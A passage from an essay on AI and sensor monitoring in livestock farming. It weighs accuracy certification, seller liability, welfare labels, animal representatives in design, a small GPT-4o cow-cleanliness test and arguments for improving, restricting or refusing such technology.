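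Engineers have a stronger reply than cost, which is that nobody certifies farmers' own ability to spot lame cows. If farmers recognise only a third of severely lame cows, keeping a mediocre camera off the market for two years leaves many lame cows without help. This is a good argument against demanding near-perfect accuracy, but sellers should still find out how accurate their products are. Regulators could let a company sell early if it clearly stated which animals and conditions it had tested. That would matter for calves and heifers, because developers have validated most dairy systems only on adult cows.

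Farmers have their own reasons to want protection. Norwegian sheep farmers told the Scottish team that they had put a lot of money into start-ups that failed, leaving them with equipment nobody could repair or update. Some had in effect paid for the product's development by buying early versions that needed expensive upgrades. These farmers would need a guarantee of repairs and updates, or a right to their money back, because a certificate of accuracy wouldn't help much with these problems.

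### Making the seller pay

Tuyttens and colleagues also suggest rules or contracts that make manufacturers liable when poor validation causes the user a loss. The EU's new product liability rules don't cover damage to property used only for work, so a dairy farmer would mostly have to get this protection through the contract. Tuyttens and colleagues don't name a seller that has agreed to such terms.

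Liability protects the farmer's interests first. A cow who limped for a month and recovered would benefit only if the threat of paying led the company to build a better system.

Making the seller pay for every missed case of mastitis could lead it to build a worse system. The seller will lower the alarm threshold until the farmer gets dozens of alerts a day, then blame the farmer for not checking them. A better contract would promise a minimum sensitivity and specificity on that particular farm. A vet could check this each year by examining the flagged cows and a random sample of the others, and the seller would refund the farmer if the system fell short. The seller would pass on the cost of the vet, but the vet would also find sick cows in the sample that nobody had noticed.

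### Saying what a system leaves out

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. Tuyttens and colleagues want sellers to stop claiming that a system can assess overall welfare, and to state in a disclaimer what it can't measure, which will usually be the animals' feelings. They also want an experienced person to assess the animals manually alongside the sensors, which the farm or its buyer would have to pay for.

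Besides misleading advertising, welfare scientists and ethicists fear that if people equate welfare with the health that sensors report, close confinement will look good, since it makes injury and disease easier to control. Disclaimers protect the animal only if the reader can do something about the gap between measured health and welfare, so they would be most useful to a supermarket buyer or an assurance scheme.

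Werkheiser's *The shape of welfare* proposes a more ambitious form of disclosure, which would show shoppers several measures of welfare at once and let them decide which they care about. Werkheiser proposes this because some ideas of welfare conflict. A hen that goes outdoors can hunt insects and satisfy her curiosity, but she is more likely to fall ill or meet a fox, and a bird of prey overhead may frighten her.

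The display would be a spider chart, with a line running out from the centre for each measure. Higher scores lie further out, and joining them makes a shape. Conflicting measures go on opposite sides, so people can see one shrink as the other grows. Shoppers could find the chart on the packet or through a code, and an app could search for products with the shape they prefer. This would protect consumers' interest in knowing what they buy, but it would protect the animals' interests only if enough shoppers acted on it. Werkheiser describes the idea as feasible in principle but doesn't cite anyone who has tried it.

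Werkheiser also hopes that people will work to make the shapes bigger over time, but the size of a spider chart is misleading. With four lines at right angles, where a and c are opposite scores and b and d are the other two,

area = ½ × (a + c) × (b + d)

An invented hen scores 8 for health, 8 for calmness, 2 for natural behaviour and 2 for company. If health is opposite natural behaviour and calmness is opposite company, the chart's area is 50 (½ × 10 × 10). If the designer puts health opposite calmness, the area is 32 (½ × 16 × 4), though her scores are the same. A hen that scored 5 on everything would also get 50, whatever the order. Anyone using these charts to compare farms would have to compare them one score at a time.

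The line for feelings is also a problem, because nobody has a validated measure of them. Leaving it blank would be more honest than filling it with output from a classifier of animal calls.

Producers would have to store the data and hand it over, which would expose them to regulators and rivals. Werkheiser suggests a voluntary label with outside assessors, as with organic food, or compensation if a government made the label compulsory. Voluntary labels tend to attract farms where welfare is already good. *AI for One Welfare* notes that raising standards through higher prices alone has had limited success, because people's purchases don't match their stated values. It suggests paying for better welfare centrally, as governments already do with farm subsidies.

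### A seat for the animal

Giersberg would bring representatives of the animal into design meetings, while people are still deciding what to build. Her reason is that developers often assume a camera can't harm an animal that doesn't notice it. The representatives could be scientists, vets, ethicists, or people from government bodies and campaign groups. Putting an object on the table to stand for the animal may help too.

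The animals would try out the technology where possible. A behavioural biologist would interpret their responses, and an ethicist would consider how the technology might change people's relationship with them. Participants would also ask whether the technology improves the animals' lives or is a "technological fix" for a practice that is bad for them anyway.

The meetings would take a few days. Acting on what the animal's representatives ask for could take far more effort, for example if one asked a developer to make a pig camera work on straw. Giersberg warns that the exercise could turn into box-ticking that other interests easily override, and the proposal gives the representatives no power to prevent this. A funder could give them some power by refusing to pay for the next stage until the developer had answered their objections in writing.

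*Animal-centred AI* (2024) takes a similar approach and argues that the effort can't succeed without involving the industry during design, presumably because a barn system that farmers don't buy won't help any animals.

*AI for One Welfare* warns that if commercial interests drive development, companies may spread measures that have little to do with welfare, use them to intensify farming, and keep the data from farmers and authorities. It adds that if animal protection groups drive it, they may spread untested ways of reading emotions, or produce expensive niche products that don't fit daily work on a farm. The paper recommends involving more welfare scientists. Most of its five contributors are welfare scientists themselves, but they also give a practical demonstration of why such knowledge is necessary.

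Researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, to judge whether cows were clean or dirty under an established welfare protocol. For each of three body parts, they showed it two clean and two dirty examples, then had it judge eight test pictures, half of them dirty, ten times each. It did best when the researchers removed everything from the pictures except the relevant body part.

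| Body part | Right overall | Dirty pictures it recognised | Clean pictures it recognised (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hind leg | 71% | 100% | 42% |
| Hindquarter | 62% | 100% | 24% |
| Udder | 52% | 75% | 29% |

The model called most clean cows dirty, perhaps partly because of brown coats and tails hanging over the legs. Eight pictures are far too few to predict its performance on a farm, and newer models may do much better. The test is still a useful example because dirt is visible and two experts had labelled the pictures. The model would have answered just as fluently if asked whether the cows were content, but nobody could have calculated the last column.

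### Who represents the representative?

People who speak for animals have interests of their own. Vets depend on farmers for their income, and the animals can't choose their vets. In a piece listed in the *News and commentary* of the Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience at the London School of Economics (LSE), Steven McCulloch argues that the American Veterinary Medical Association should stop supporting efforts to overturn Proposition 12, a Californian law that sets minimum space for some farm animals. *Who speaks for pigs?*, also listed there, discusses the "capture" of the American veterinary profession, a description most vets may well disagree with.

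Welfare scientists often depend less on farmers, but they need grants and access to farms, and companies can offer both. They also hold different theories of welfare, which is why the European and Australian reviewers of gestation stalls disagreed. A company that could choose between these reviewers would know in advance which group would approve its product.

Campaign groups are freer to criticise the industry. But a group that wants to end animal farming may oppose a device that would spare this year's chickens some pain, on the grounds that it makes chicken farming more respectable. Ethicists disagree along similar lines. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch explain in *The dangers of AI farming* that utilitarians will probably accept monitoring without personal care if the animals do just as well, while people drawn to care ethics think the caring relationship has value in itself. Knowing what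 a cow thinks of her milking robot can't settle which of these views better represents her interests.

Representation is still worthwhile despite these problems, because people in a design meeting make decisions for the animal whether or not it has a representative there. The problems do affect how to choose one. Someone other than the company should pay the representatives. Representatives should say which account of welfare they use and what evidence would change their minds, and they should refer to choice experiments where these exist. When they disagree, the record should give both opinions, because an average of two theories of welfare would represent neither person's view, nor the pig's interests.

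### Four limits on AI in farming

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch argue that AI monitoring helps farms that use cages most. Where cages are stacked four tiers high, workers have to climb through air full of ammonia to find sick and dead birds, so monitoring saves more labour there than in a barn. Monitoring may improve the lives of caged birds but still leave the average bird worse off if it leads to more birds being caged.

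In an invented example, 40 of every 100 hens live in cages, with a welfare score of 2 out of 10, and 60 live in barns, with a score of 5. The average is 3.8. Monitoring raises the score in cages to 3, but it also makes caged eggs so cheap that 80 of every 100 hens now live in cages. The average falls to 3.4, although welfare has improved in cages and is no worse in barns. A cage ban would prevent this shift, but many countries don't have one.

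Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch propose four principles in response.

| Principle | Whom it protects | Who would have to act | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must not justify denser stocking or a shift to cages | Animals | Lawmakers | The EU allows more broilers per square metre where mortality is low; the US has no federal limit |
| Companies publish the welfare problems they detect and their response | Animals and consumers | Companies, under pressure from law or buyers | The EU public has no general right to farm readings |
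| Companies answer for problems they detect and neglect, and may not reduce sensitivity to avoid false alarms | Animals | Regulators | An ignored alert could count as evidence in an English cruelty case, but no rule governs the setting |
| Decisions that farmers make now stay with farmers | Farmers | Technology companies, retailers and large meat companies | Contracts mostly decide |

The principle on stocking density would be hard to enforce as worded, because a company that wants more birds per house can give a reason other than AI. A fixed limit, regardless of technology, would be simpler. In the EU, this would mean ending the higher density allowed for houses with low mortality. A farmer at the highest density would have to drop from 42 to 39 kg per square metre. In a house of 1,500 square metres, that would leave the farmer with about 1,800 fewer birds to sell, at 2.5 kg each.

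The ban on reducing sensitivity is meant for cases like broken keel bones in hens. A company could set its system to flag only the worst breaks and still truthfully advertise that it detects them. But a farmer with too many alarms checks a smaller share of them, so a rule that fixed a high sensitivity could mean fewer sick animals get care. The rule also takes a decision away from farmers whose robots have adjustable limits, which goes against the fourth principle. Companies could instead publish the sensitivity of the setting in use and the share of alerts that someone checked. An inspector could then see whether the farm had turned the alarm down or ignored it.

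Nobody has adopted the four principles as a code. In late November 2026, LSE's *Animals and AI* programme, led by Birch, listed a "major independent report on the sector" as current work, along with projects on fish farming and slaughterhouse monitoring.

*Artificial intelligence and animal farming* (2026), which presents a scenario for 2032 developed with people from the sector, also recommends ethical guidelines and better guidance on sharing data, and warns policymakers against relying only on technical solutions. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch point out that guidelines can easily become useless. In 2019 an EU working group said that AI systems should take other living beings into account, which doesn't rule out anything farms do. A review of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines concluded that they mainly served as marketing.

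### Improve, restrict or refuse

Nearly everyone who makes these proposals wants a person to stay responsible for the animals. They disagree about whether to promote better monitoring on existing farms.

One argument for improving the systems is that they can help the animals already in barns. People miss many lame and sick animals, and sensors can keep monitoring at night. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch are not optimists, but they acknowledge that sensors could spare cattle unpleasant handling, such as having their temperature taken, and that location tracking could let some of them graze freely instead of being tethered. *Agency in Livestock Farming* looks for designs that give animals more choice. Many farmers also like the systems they have. The Norwegian sheep farmers felt more in control of their flocks, and some felt closer to their sheep, though Baxter and colleagues observe that the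 relationship they described was rather one-sided.

The meat industry's history gives reason to doubt that AI monitoring will benefit animals. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on farm animal welfare, argues that the industry quickly adopted technologies that raised efficiency, such as antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, and largely avoided those that helped animals. These include immunocastration, a vaccine that replaces the surgical castration of piglets, and technology that identifies male chicks in the egg, so that hatcheries don't kill them after they hatch. This is good evidence of what the industry buys when it is free to choose. Laws can change that choice, and the EU now plans to end the systematic killing of male chicks, so the record supports regulating farms more than it supports giving up on AI monitoring.

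Workers' objections are more practical. One stock-worker in a pig trial told the Scottish researchers, "I'm paid to watch the animals, not this", meaning the camera. Others said they had no time to act on its information on top of their regular work. Farms would need more staff to fix this, which would remove some of the savings that made the camera attractive.

People who want to restrict the technology can accept all its benefits and still want limits on crowding and cages, because a farm could otherwise use every gain to keep more animals. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch think a complete ban on AI would be unworkable, because lawmakers would have to distinguish AI-assisted farming from farming with ordinary computers, which increasingly come with AI. That objection seems right for software, but a ban on a type of housing is much easier to write because an inspector can see whether a farm uses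 cages.

The case for refusing is that charities would be using donors' money to make the industry more profitable. Collectively Gary (2026), in *Factory Farming 2.0*, attacks animal charities that develop and finance farm technology. The main example is Frontier Husbandry, a nonprofit that was hiring staff to run a commercial broiler farm, where it would raise chickens for six weeks and sell them for slaughter. Its donors would pay for failed experiments that a producer would never risk funding. On this view, the charity lowers the industry's costs and improves its reputation with money that could have gone towards ending factory farming. Payne (2026), in *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms*, reports similar criticism that pain-detection technology may do more to prop up the system than to improve it.

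How strong the refusal case is depends partly on numbers. If a technology cuts each animal's suffering by a share s, total suffering still rises if the number of animals grows by more than

s ÷ (1 − s)

For a cut of 10%, the number would have to grow by more than 11%. If people buy 0.6% more chicken for every 1% fall in price, which is an assumption, the price would have to fall by about 19%. Few monitors could do that. But suppose another product cuts suffering by only 0.5% and the price by 2%. The number of chickens then grows by 1.2%, well above the 0.5% that would cancel the benefit, and total suffering rises. A charity that funded the first product and refused the second would do better than one that funded or refused both. (The sum counts every additional chicken's life as a harm, which someone who thinks those lives are worth living would reject.)

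People who favour refusal can reply that they worry less about price than about delayed reform. Monitored farms may reassure shoppers and politicians, and so delay laws that would close the worst of these farms. No formula based on the price of chicken can capture this effect. Nobody has measured it, and monitoring could have the opposite effect if published data showed the public how many animals are lame.

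Werkheiser, following the philosopher Paul Thompson, answers that whether people should eat animals is a separate question from how to improve existing farms, and that the second question matters to the animals. This is convincing for a hen who is alive now, but less so for how a charity should spend its budget, because money spent on improving broiler sheds can't also fund a campaign against them.

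Refusal by charities also wouldn't stop companies like Muyuan, which already has more than three million devices. But charities can influence the technology that producers wouldn't pay to develop, and the terms on which producers get it. A charity that develops a way to find lame chickens could license it only to farms that accept a limit on stocking density and publish how many lame birds they found and treated. Some producers would turn it down, and the charity would learn how much of their interest had depended on keeping more birds.
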